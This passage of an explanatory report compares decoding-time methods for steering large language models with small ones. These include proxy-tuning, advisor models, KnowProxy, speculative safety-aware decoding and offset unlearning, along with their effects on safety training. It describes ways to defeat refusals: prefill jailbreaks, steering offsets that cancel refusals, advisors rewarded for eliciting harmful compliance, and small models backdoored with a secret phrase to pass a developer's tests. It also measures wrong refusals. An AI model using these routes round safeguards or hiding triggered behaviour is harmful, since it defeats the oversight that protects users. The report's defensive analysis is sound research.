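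### Who can use proxy-tuning

**The developer** can use every version of the method. Its engineers can read all the logits, continue any partial answer, and apply an offset to the hidden reasoning as well as to the final text. They might use a small tuned model to try out a change before paying to train it into the large one. The method gives the developer no new way round its own safety training, because the developer can already produce a model without that training.

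**A cloud company that hosts the model** has the same technical means if it holds the weights and its engineers can change how the model runs. Its contract may forbid this for a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which Microsoft offers through Azure. With an open-weight model, the host only has to follow the licence, and could run customers' small models next to the large one or send them all the logits. Some customers might then be able to use proxy-tuning on a model too big for their own machines. However, the host doesn't have to offer either service just because the weights are public.

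A paying customer can't use standard proxy-tuning on GPT-6 Astra because it needs log probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't return for this model. It also needs to continue a partial answer, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model isn't available through the older completions service that allowed this. Price would be a smaller obstacle. At Astra's listed rates, steering the 500-token answer from the GPT-3.5 example would cost about $2.27, compared with 2.7 cents for an ordinary request.

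Even if OpenAI returned log probabilities for Astra's final answer, the model's permanent reasoning would create a further problem. Reasoning that the customer can neither see nor steer would already have determined most of the answer. The small models would have to predict the answer's next token without access to that reasoning, so their offset might bear little relation to what the large model was doing. A customer could change the answer's wording but would have much less influence over its substance.

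With a model whose reasoning can be turned off, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, a customer could probably still steer a one-word or one-letter answer, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's documented maximum of 20 log probabilities would make it less likely that a relevant option was missing. This might suit a company that sorts insurance claims or support messages into a few categories. But the company would have to turn reasoning off to apply the correction, and reasoning might improve the results more than the correction would.

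OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra either, so its customers can use only prompting, retrieval and methods that need just the finished text. A few people may get more access, since a developer can give safety testers log probabilities or logits by private agreement without changing its public service.

**A user of an open-weight model** has everything the method needs. The main constraint is hardware. At two bytes per weight, a 70B model needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and a pair of 7B models adds 28. Someone who can run the large model can usually run the small ones too, on rented machines if necessary. Proxy-tuning is most attractive to people with enough computing power to run a large model but not to train it.

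For the strongest proprietary models, standard proxy-tuning is available only to the developer's staff, staff at some of its hosts and perhaps a few outside testers. Anyone who stole the weights could also use it, but they could retrain the model instead.

### What a developer could check before offering it as a service

A developer could offer customers proxy-tuning without sending them any logits. The customer would tune a small model supplied by the developer and upload the result. The developer's servers would run the large model and both versions of the small one, add the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's, and return only text. This would avoid the leak that Carlini and colleagues found, and competitors would see only ordinary answers. The customer would also send one request instead of hundreds, and the small models could take the large model's reasoning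 as input.

The developer couldn't check the customer's training data for harmful material because the data would stay private. But it could examine how the training had changed the small model before using that model with the large one. A small model takes little compute to run, so the developer could give it thousands of harmful requests and compare its responses with those of the untuned version.

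It could use the same comparison to estimate the effect on the large model. Suppose the developer's small chat model begins 90 per cent of its responses to a set of harmful requests by refusing and 10 per cent by complying. After the customer's tuning, the figures are 30 and 70 per cent. Tuning has divided the probability of refusal by three and multiplied the probability of compliance by seven. If the large model refuses 99 per cent of the time by itself, the equation predicts the following.

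| Strength of the offset (α) | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (large model alone) | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |

These numbers are invented, and they treat a refusal as a single choice when a real one extends over many tokens. Still, the example illustrates why a developer would want to control the strength setting, and why testing the small model alone wouldn't be enough. A customer's model could look only moderately worse than the original and still remove most of the large model's refusals at a high setting. The developer would need to test the full combination at every strength it allowed. It could then reject the upload, lower the limit or ask the customer what the model was for. The same tests might also flag a model from a well-meaning customer whose training had weakened refusals by accident.

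Checks could continue once the service was running. OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-5.6's output as the model generates it, to detect misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The classifiers can block a response or pause it for several seconds to review it. OpenAI warns that they sometimes interfere with legitimate work. It also lets businesses attach an anonymous identifier to each user, which helps OpenAI trace repeated violations. With a proxy-tuned model, the developer's own servers would produce the combined text, so the developer could apply the same controls and the customer could not switch them off.

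Testing before release would quickly catch a small model that complies with every harmful request. But someone determined to get past the tests could tune a model to behave normally unless a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. The developer would be unlikely to include that phrase in its tests, so it would have to rely on its classifiers to recognise the model's harmful answers.

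## Customisation with few calls or text alone

Most customers of the strongest proprietary models get only finished text, probably in part because companies want to make copying harder. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to pair a small tuned model with a large one using very few of the large model's probabilities, or none. The large model writes the final answer in some of these methods, and the small model writes it in others. This matters for safety because the large model's safety training affects only the text it produces itself.

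### Estimating the large model's scores

Consistent proxy tuning trains the small model as part of the combination, so it needs the large model's scores for every training example. Xie and colleagues replaced most of those scores with estimates from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points, giving the closest points the most influence. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and this uncertainty grows as the nearest known points get further away.

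The method has four steps:

1. The small untuned model processes the whole training set. A program keeps an example only if its text and the small model's scores for it both differ enough from those of every example already kept. The user sends the kept examples, usually about 1 per cent of the set, to the large model and records its scores.
2. The user fits the Gaussian process to those scores, so that it can estimate what the large model would have answered for the rest.
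3. The small model trains on the full set, with the estimates standing in for the large model. Where an estimate is especially uncertain, the program asks the large model after all.
4. Once the system is in use, the program calls the large model for every request and combines the scores of all three models, as in ordinary proxy-tuning.

On the largest training set, this cut the number of training calls from nearly 393,000 to about 2,750. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over the same 11 sets of questions as before.

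| Small and large model | Consistent proxy tuning | Gaussian-process method | Share of the training calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 1.38 |
| Mistral 7B, versions 0.1 and 0.2 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 91.8 | 92.1 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B | 92.8 | 92.5 | 1.51 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise the gain over the untuned large model, but the fully tuned small model achieves most of that gain alone. The combination beat it by 1.3 to 1.7 points in three of the four pairs and scored 0.4 points lower with Mistral.

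Very rough estimates seem to be enough. The researchers fitted the Gaussian process to only two of the large model's answers for a test of grammatical judgement with 8,551 training examples, and the method still performed well. They suggest that the process captures the broad pattern of the large model's answers, and that its errors may help by keeping the small model from relying too closely on those answers. It's also possible that the small model needs little from the large one on tasks like these. With much smaller training sets, the method averaged 72.9 per cent, hardly better than the 72.5 per cent for plain proxy-tuning, which makes no calls during training. The difference was larger on six harder sets of questions with full training data (73.5 against 69.3 per cent).

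The researchers also tested Qwen-Plus, whose service returned the top five log probabilities for each token. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether one statement follows from another, so that both answers would nearly always be in the top five. Fitting the Gaussian process took 31 calls. With a 14B model as the small model, accuracy rose from 90.9 to 93.5 per cent, or seven more correct answers out of 275. The tuned 14B model alone scored 92.4 per cent, and Qwen-Plus with ten worked examples in its prompt scored 91.6 per cent.

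The savings apply only to training. Every later question still needs a call that returns log probabilities, so the method wouldn't work with GPT-6 Astra.

### Training a small model on the large model's reasoning

*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses only the large model's text, not its probabilities. For each training question, the large model is prompted to write several pieces of relevant knowledge (facts, principles or reasoning steps) and to state its confidence in each. A program discards the pieces with low confidence. The small model then learns to produce the training set's correct answer from the question and the remaining pieces.

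Since only text passes between the models, they can have different vocabularies. The researchers could also swap the large model without retraining the small one. For example, a small model that had learned from Llama's knowledge could use ChatGPT's instead.

When the system is in use, the large model also gives its own answer and its confidence in that answer. The program multiplies all the confidence figures together. In one example from the researchers' slides, figures of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.87 give 0.70, which is above the cut-off, so the program uses the large model's answer directly. In another, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.82 give 0.46, which is below it, so the small model answers instead. The product shrinks with every piece of knowledge (ten pieces at 0.95 each give only 0.60), so the cut-off has to suit the number of pieces. The method also depends on the large model estimating its own reliability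 well.

The Paper Notes website's summary of *KnowProxy* gives average results over nine sets of reasoning questions, with Llama 3.2 3B as the large model and Llama 3.2 1B as the small one.

| Approach | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1B model, tuned directly | 73.0 |
| 3B model, prompted to reason step by step | 73.1 |
| Proxy-tuning | 71.9 |
| KnowProxy | 78.2 |
| 3B model, tuned directly | 81.6 |

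With GPT-3.5 as the large model and the same 1B small model, accuracy rose from 76.9 to 80.9 per cent. Much of this gain came from training the small model. On four of the question sets, average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 75.1 per cent when the small model received the knowledge without having trained on it. The average was 77.5 per cent when the training material also included GPT-3.5's own answers, because the small model picked up GPT-3.5's mistakes.

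### Dividing the work with the provider

*CBP-Tuning* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a provider that wants to help with customisation. It uses soft prompts, which are lists of numbers placed before the numerical form of the user's text. Developers can tune a soft prompt much as they tune weights, and it needn't correspond to any words.

The provider trains a small network, the prompt generator, on material from a field such as medicine. This network turns each request, together with a list of 500 numbers, into a soft prompt. The user then searches for the 500 numbers that work best for a particular task, using an algorithm called CMA-ES. The algorithm proposes a batch of candidates, measures the model's error with each, and concentrates the next batch around the better ones. The user doesn't need the model's weights or the hardware to train it. In the financial tests,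 the user had only 16 examples.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of medical questions and three of financial ones, in per cent.

| Model | Field | Untuned | After the provider's training | After the user's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 1.5 | 24.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Medicine | 12.0 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Medicine | 39.1 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 13.6 | 42.8 | 47.6 |
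| Llama 2 13B | Finance | 39.6 | 61.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Finance | 61.1 | 68.5 | 73.5 |

Most of the gain in medicine came from the provider's training. The user's search added between 0.9 and 4.4 points there, and 4.8 to 7.5 in finance. The medical questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent. Llama 2 7B went from mostly failing to give a usable answer to doing slightly better than chance. An older method that searches for a soft prompt without a prompt generator lowered the same model's average by six points on four sets of commonsense questions.

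A provider would have to accept soft prompts and return either the model's error or the probabilities needed to calculate it. The commercial chat services discussed so far take text instead. Zhao and colleagues say their method spares users from uploading private data, but the large model runs on the provider's machines, so the user's examples must reach those machines in some form each time the algorithm tests a candidate. The user does avoid giving the provider a training set to keep.

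### Training a small model to give advice

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Advisor Models, a method that trains a small open-weight model to write advice for a large one. The method works through text alone. The small model reads a request and writes a few sentences of advice, a program adds them to the prompt, and the large model writes the answer. For harder tasks, the large model makes a first attempt, the small model comments on it, and the large model revises.

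The small model is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several pieces of advice for the same request, the large model writes an answer using each one, and a program or another model scores the answers. Training then makes the small model more likely to give the advice that led to above-average scores.

In one test, the system wrote book and film reviews for five named people. Each preferred a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, but the prompt didn't mention it. The score was

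$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{|L - P|}{P}}$$

where $L$ is the review's length and $P$ is the preferred length. If someone wants 200 words, a 300-word review scores 0.67 and a 400-word one 0.5. Before training, the small model invented preferences, recommending 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein* for a reader who wanted ten. Afterwards it recommended eight to ten. The reviews, written by GPT-4o mini, then averaged 0.94 out of 1, better than when the researchers listed everyone's preferences in the prompt.

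Training an advisor takes many calls to the large model. With 200 examples, 20 passes and eight pieces of advice per example on each pass, it takes 32,000 calls, which Asawa and colleagues estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model. They trained their advisors with cheaper models and then gave the advice to stronger ones.

| Task | Large model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
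| Tax calculations, correct | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Fixing software, average steps (lower is better) | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Translating from Kalamang, similarity to a human translation | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Reviews of the preferred length, average score | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 |

The tax test had only 25 problems, all from the easiest level. On software problems, the advice cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17 per cent without affecting how many it solved. The abstract's figure of 24.6 per cent matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training. On Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, GPT-5 was already close to a human expert's score of 51.6, so advice could add little. Advice made no significant difference on a standard set of mathematics problems, where a 7B advisor had nothing to add to what GPT-4o mini could already do.

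An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on the tax problems from 64.8 to 52.0 per cent, while a trained one raised it to 76.8. A 3B advisor achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement gained by applying reinforcement learning directly to an open-weight 7B model, so someone who has the weights would still do better to train the large model.

### A hospital's discharge letters

Suppose a hospital wants to draft discharge letters in its house style, which puts changes to medicines first and, on some wards, limits letters to 200 words. It has the notes from 200 past cases and the letter a doctor approved for each.

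With KnowProxy, the hospital would send each set of notes to the large model and ask what the letter should cover. The reply might list the diagnosis, a new dose and a date for a blood test. The hospital would then train a small model, on its own machines, to turn the notes and these points into the approved letter. When a new patient goes home, the hospital would send the notes to the provider, and the small model would write the letter using the points that come back.

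The hospital would have to switch off KnowProxy's usual way of choosing which model answers. Otherwise the large model would write the letters for which its confidence was high, and they would be in the wrong style, because confidence about a patient's diagnosis doesn't show whether a model's writing will match the hospital's preferences. Lee and colleagues tested mainly reasoning questions with short answers, so it is uncertain how well a small model would handle whole letters.

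With Advisor Models, the small model would read the notes and write advice, such as to start with the medicines the patient has stopped taking and to keep the letter under 200 words. The notes and the advice would both go to the provider, where the large model would write the letter. A program at the hospital would score each letter against the house style. This resembles the test with reviews, but with wards in place of named readers.

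In both cases, the hospital can keep the approved letters to itself but has to send the patients' notes to the provider. With KnowProxy, it could collect the large model's points once and reuse them throughout training. Training an advisor on Asawa and colleagues' schedule would mean sending each patient's notes 160 times. The hospital could avoid this by training the advisor with an open-weight model on its own machines, since advice seems to transfer between models, but it would still have to send every new patient's notes to the provider.

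OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement forbids customers to process protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum, and even then only some services are suitable. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers are responsible for complying with the law when they use its products in healthcare. A hospital that can't send notes to any outside company would have to run every model itself.

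### Which model writes the final text

The four methods need different access and produce the final answer in different ways.

| Method | What the provider must supply | What produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | A few log probabilities | The customer's program, from all three models' scores |
| KnowProxy | Text | The large model if confident, otherwise the small one |
| CBP-Tuning | Soft prompts, and the model's error | The large model |
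| Advisor Models | Text | The large model |

None of these experiments measured the effect on safety training, so the consequences for safety have to be inferred from how the methods work. With Advisor Models, the large model's safety training still applies to the final text. The provider can also screen the request, the advice and the answer. Xie and colleagues accidentally triggered such a filter when Alibaba's service blocked two of the 277 questions in their harmless logic test. Anthropic's service-specific terms let the company retain customers' inputs to and outputs from models it designates as "Covered Models", and review them for safety.

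Someone could misuse the method by rewarding an advisor for advice that gets a large model to comply with harmful requests. The large model's safety training would then have to withstand prompts that improve as the advisor trains. Training against a commercial service would involve sending thousands of harmful requests, which the provider could notice. Training against an open-weight model would avoid this, and some of what the advisor learned might transfer to the commercial model.

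With KnowProxy, the provider never sees the answers that the small model writes, so its filters and the large model's safety training cover only the question and the knowledge that the large model supplies. A debt collector could ask a large model for an accurate summary of the law on unpaid bills and have a local model turn it into a threatening letter. The large model might have refused to write the letter, but there would be no grounds for refusing to write the summary. It could still refuse to supply information that is dangerous in itself, which a small model would often lack. These safeguards therefore work better against dangerous information than against harmful uses of ordinary information.

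The same gap affects well-meaning users. If the large model lists a new dose correctly and the hospital's small model copies it wrongly into the letter, the provider cannot catch the error, so the hospital would need its own checks.

In CBP-Tuning, the large model still writes the answers, but a text filter can't screen a soft prompt, so the provider would have to rely more on screening the answers. In the Gaussian-process method, the large model's scores reflect its tendency to refuse, but the small model's offset could outweigh that tendency, as in ordinary proxy-tuning.

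### What providers' terms allow

Some of these methods resemble distillation. The Gaussian process imitates the large model's scores, though only for one task. KnowProxy trains the small model on text that the large model wrote, but the answers the small model learns to give come from the customer's data. The customer keeps a small model that has learned from the large one's output, although Lee and colleagues describe the method as adapting the large model's reasoning to a task.

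OpenAI's Services Agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A model that sorts insurance claims with the Gaussian-process method would probably qualify. The hospital's letter-writer wouldn't, because it generates text, so the agreement would bar it if it competes with OpenAI. The agreement doesn't define "compete", but a model that one hospital uses for its own letters seems much less likely to count as competing than one it sells to other hospitals as a replacement for ChatGPT.

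Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted on the website ConductAtlas, bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing AI models without the company's express approval. Anthropic's terms for schools include the same clause, which has no general exception for classifiers.

Training an advisor also uses the large model's output, but only to score the advice, and the advisor doesn't learn to reproduce it. An advisor is of little use without a large model to advise, so it would be hard to call it a competitor. However, OpenAI's agreement separately forbids customers to bypass its safety measures, so training an advisor to get round OpenAI's refusals would break that rule even if the advisor isn't a competitor.

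## Adding safety with a small model

A small model can also make a large one refuse more reliably. Proxy-tuning cut Llama 2's toxic output to zero, and emulated fine-tuning made harmlessness adjustable, but both started with base models that had no safety training. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, started with chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and wanted to make them able to stop partway through a harmful answer without retraining the large model or slowing it down.

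### Refusals that last beyond the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96 per cent of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a base model tends to continue such an opening with a refusal. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2 per cent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

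The chat model also tends to keep complying once an answer has started to comply. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, they got a harmful result 42 per cent of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57 per cent. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model with deep safety alignment can recover from a harmful start and refuse.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun to help. People who write example answers don't include ones that do this. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful openings to penalise.

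Qi and colleagues therefore tuned the chat model on 256 examples that paired a harmful instruction with a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same. The success rate of the prefill attack fell to 2.8 per cent with five prefilled tokens and 4.5 per cent with 40. On a test of open-ended requests, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

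Even this deeper training becomes less effective in longer answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with deep safety alignment by starting its answers with 500 tokens of harmful text. The model refused between 47 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused.

### How far to follow the small model

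Wang and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' method to tune TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. Their program then combined its predictions with those of a larger chat model:

$$P(x) = P_{\text{large}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(P_{\text{small}}(x) - P_{\text{large}}(x)\big)$$

This resembles the proxy-tuning equation, but it uses probabilities instead of logits and subtracts the large model's own predictions instead of a small untuned model's. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore moves the result from the large model's predictions to the small model's, so the large model picks up TinyLlama's weaknesses along with its caution. When the researchers kept the strength fixed, high values made the large model worse at arithmetic and low values gave too little protection.

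Their solution, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), switches between a helpful setting and a safe one:

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens and the large model processes them in one pass, as in the speculative decoding that Mitchell and colleagues used.
2. The program combines the two models' probabilities and picks a token at each position. If its choice differs from the draft, TinyLlama starts a new draft from there.
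3. After every seven tokens, the program calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that came from TinyLlama's drafts. If the ratio is low, it uses the safe setting for the next seven tokens, and otherwise the helpful one.

On a harmless request, both models should try to help and mostly agree. If an attack has worked on the large model but not on TinyLlama, they should disagree sharply. The threshold starts at 0.6, so at least five of the first seven tokens must match for the program to stay in the helpful setting. The threshold drops by 0.1 each time the setting stays the same, since the models tend to agree more as an answer gets longer.

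For Llama 2, α is 0.3 in the helpful setting and 0.8 in the safe one. The helpful setting mostly chooses from tokens that both models rank highly. The safe setting chooses from the top ten tokens of either model, so a refusal remains possible even if the large model gives it a very low probability. In this invented example, the large model has already begun a harmful answer.

| | Continue the answer | Begin a refusal |
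|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Small model | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Combined, helpful setting | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Combined, safe setting | 0.26 | 0.68 |

The program starts in the helpful setting and can't switch until it has written seven tokens. By then the answer may already have gone wrong, so a small model with only shallow alignment would be of little use.

Ordinary speculative decoding would not add safety, because the large model determines every token in the final text. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, showed this by training a draft model to prefer harmful answers. With the temperature at zero, the final text was identical to that produced with a normal draft model in all 4,006 comparisons. SSD lets the small model influence the final text by checking its drafts against the combined prediction.

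Commercial services don't return the probabilities that this requires, so in practice only someone who runs the large model can use SSD.

### Safety, wrong refusals and speed

The table compares SSD on Llama 2 7B Chat with three alternatives: no defence, SafeDecoding (an earlier method described below), and tuning the large model itself for deep alignment. The attack supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, and another AI model judged the results. The figures for wrong refusals come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects.

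| | No defence | SafeDecoding | Large model tuned | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (%) | 34.2 | 34.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Wrong refusals, AI judge (%) | 20.0 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Wrong refusals, keyword search (%) | 26.8 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 30.4 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Time per token (no defence = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

SSD gave nearly as much protection as tuning the large model and caused far fewer wrong refusals. With SSD, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.6 per cent to 9.7 per cent as the harmful opening grew from 10 to 40 tokens. The researchers did not test longer openings, but the Gemma result suggests that the figure would keep rising.

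They ran the same attack on three other models, using Llama 3.2 1B in place of TinyLlama for Llama 3.1.

| Large model | Successful attacks, no defence (%) | With SSD (%) | GSM8K, no defence | With SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 32.4 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 10.3 | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.8 | 5.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 |

The 13B model lost almost a fifth of its arithmetic score. The match ratio measures disagreement, and two models can disagree because a problem is too hard for the smaller one. The program may then treat a difficult sum as a risky request and give TinyLlama more influence when it is least useful. Ratings of general answers fell by less than 4 per cent for the Llama 2 models and Vicuna, but helpfulness fell by 7 per cent for Llama 3.1.

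Tuning Llama 3.1 directly protected it better than SSD did, with 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeding, but the model's arithmetic score fell from 81.8 to 10.3. This comparison favours SSD, though a developer would surely tune its own model more carefully. For Vicuna, at least, the researchers reused Qi and colleagues' default training data, whose ordinary answers came from Llama 2. This changed Vicuna's conversational style and may also have reduced its ability.

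Wang and colleagues also tested three kinds of attack that alter or disguise the request. On Llama 2, SSD did about as well as the other defences. On Vicuna, it cut the attacks' success rates from 58–86 per cent to 8–18 per cent, while SafeDecoding cut them to 4 per cent or less. The researchers suspect that TinyLlama and Vicuna write too differently, even though they share a vocabulary.

Compared with running the large model alone, SSD cut the time per token by 8 per cent for Vicuna, 11 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 29 per cent for the 13B model. Many companies already use ordinary speculative decoding, and for them SSD might be no faster, or even slower. The researchers did not compare SSD with ordinary speculative decoding, and they lacked the hardware to test anything larger than 13B.

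### SafeDecoding (2024)

SSD builds on *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which used the same equation with a guide model as large as the model it protects. The researchers had a chat model answer 36 harmful requests, kept the refusals, and used LoRA to tune a copy of the model on those refusals. They applied the equation to only the first two tokens of each answer, with α set to 3, and the original model wrote the rest.

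Steering two tokens was enough to change most answers. On Vicuna 7B, SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six kinds of attack from 40–100 per cent to 0–9 per cent. Answers took 7 per cent longer to generate. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1 per cent for Vicuna and 5 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat.

These success rates come from a search for typical refusal phrases, which counts any answer containing one as safe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied, and a phrase search can miss such cases. They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were, and those ratings fell too. But SafeDecoding made no difference to the prefill attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, because it steers only the opening of an answer, which in that attack the attacker supplies.

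Later tests of SafeDecoding gave mixed results. *DETAM* (2025) confirmed the strong protection on Llama 2 7B Chat, where average attack success fell from 46 to 1.8 per cent, but wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 32 to 77.6 per cent. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of defences on Llama 3.1 8B, wrong refusals fell slightly, from 8 to 6.4 per cent, so the effect on wrong refusals depends heavily on the model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven types of attack on two other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, SafeDecoding blocked 32.7 per cent of attempts, barely more than the 31 per cent that failed with no defence. On Mistral 7B, it blocked 19.3 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent that failed with no defence.

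How researchers count refusals also affects the results. In Wang and colleagues' test, SafeDecoding's rate of wrong refusals was 65.6 per cent by keyword search but 28.4 per cent according to an AI judge. Many of the answers that the keyword search counted as refusals probably opened with an apology and then helped anyway.

### Offset unlearning (2024)

A deployer may want a model to stop revealing certain facts, such as private details it memorised in training. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of small models to do this for a large model whose weights are unavailable. The method uses the proxy-tuning equation and, as in consistent proxy tuning, trains one of the small models until the combined prediction no longer gives the unwanted answers.

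They tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, with 7B models steering Llama 2 13B Chat. They first trained the models on facts about all 200 authors, then tried to suppress the facts about ten of them. The table shows the percentage of the correct answer that appeared in the model's text after training that penalised the unwanted answers. They adjusted each method until the model showed roughly as little knowledge of the ten authors as a model never trained on them.

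| Questions about | Before | 13B model tuned directly | Offset from small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten authors to forget | 95.6 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| The other 190 invented authors | 96.3 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Real authors | 85.2 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| General facts | 87.7 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

The offset damaged real knowledge less than direct tuning did, but it did more damage to knowledge of the other invented authors, which closely resembled the material to be forgotten. Training the small model instead to say that it lacked the information kept the score for those authors at 72.4. But the researchers' direct measurements showed that the combination still gave the "forgotten" answers a probability of 91.5 per cent.

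*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) argues that this way of training the small model can't avoid garbled output or the loss of other knowledge. It proposes training one small model to remember only the unwanted material, then subtracting its logits from the large model's. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) credits this simpler method with reducing both problems.

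"Unlearning" overstates what either technique does, since the large model's weights still hold the facts. When Huang and colleagues halved the strength of the offset, the model again gave the right answer to a question about one of the ten authors. At five times the normal strength, it wrote gibberish. The method also needs the large model's logits, and Huang and colleagues were already worried in 2024 that companies were restricting access to logits. Their experiments used only open-weight models.

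### Who the protection binds

Anyone who runs the large model can leave the small one out. This takes no special skill with an open-weight model, because the download contains only the large model. Someone who wants harmful answers from Llama 2, for example, has no reason to load TinyLlama beside it. Qi and colleagues point out that attackers can easily control how an open-weight model generates text.

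The situation is different for a company that hosts an open-weight model for others, because its customers can't change the program on its servers. They might be able to use prefill to start a harmful answer themselves, but SSD would protect against this. The company could also turn prefill off, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.6, which would remove the most direct form of the attack without extra computation. SSD would then be useful mainly against disguised requests, where its results were less consistent.

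With methods that work while the model runs, a deployer can respond quickly to a new attack without retraining, and can quickly undo the change if it causes trouble. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They reviewed 27 such methods and found that researchers rarely measured side effects such as wrong refusals. SSD is not strictly training-free because someone has to train the small model, but training a model of TinyLlama's size takes little compute. At two bytes per weight, the small model adds about 2 gigabytes to the 26 that Llama 2 13B needs.

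A deployer would also need a suitable small model for every vocabulary its models use. TinyLlama works with Llama 2 and Vicuna but not with Llama 3.1, which has a different vocabulary. A byte-level method like Hayase and colleagues' could in principle remove this restriction, but generating text one byte at a time would probably cancel out the gain in speed.

Tuning the large model itself takes longer and, in these experiments, harmed its arithmetic more. But the safeguard is then part of the weights, so people who would not have added one get it too, unless they deliberately remove it. SSD has to be installed separately, so those people would go without it.

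## Safety training in models with downloadable weights

When safety training is part of a model's weights, everyone who downloads the model gets it, including people who want to remove it. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that someone could undo the safety training in then-current open-weight models during decoding, without further training. They concluded that open access to language models needs rethinking, even for models that have had safety training.

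Anyone who holds a model's weights can already retrain it, and a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo its safety training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they tune it on ordinary data. Decoding-time methods therefore make released models less safe only to the extent that they are cheaper or easier than retraining.

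### Steering or retraining

The difference in training compute can be large, as the Llama 2 tests showed, and a method that needs no further training saves even more. These savings matter most for the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Steering would let these groups skip the fine-tuning, but they would still have to run the models.

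For someone who only wants a model to stop refusing, using small tuned models may reduce the training needed only slightly. The Llama 2 tests used thousands of training examples, and undoing safety training takes far fewer. It also has to be done only once, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. That copy runs at normal speed without small models beside it, so most people who could get such a copy would have no reason to steer the original.

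The comparison with retraining applies only to people who have the weights. If a cloud company shared all of an open-weight model's logits, its customers could steer the model without being able to retrain it. For them, a decoding-time method would be a new way around the safety training, although the company could still block harmful text.

Steering also tends to work less well than retraining, especially on arithmetic and long reasoning problems. If harmful tasks follow the same pattern, someone who wanted help with a long technical project would get more from a retrained model.

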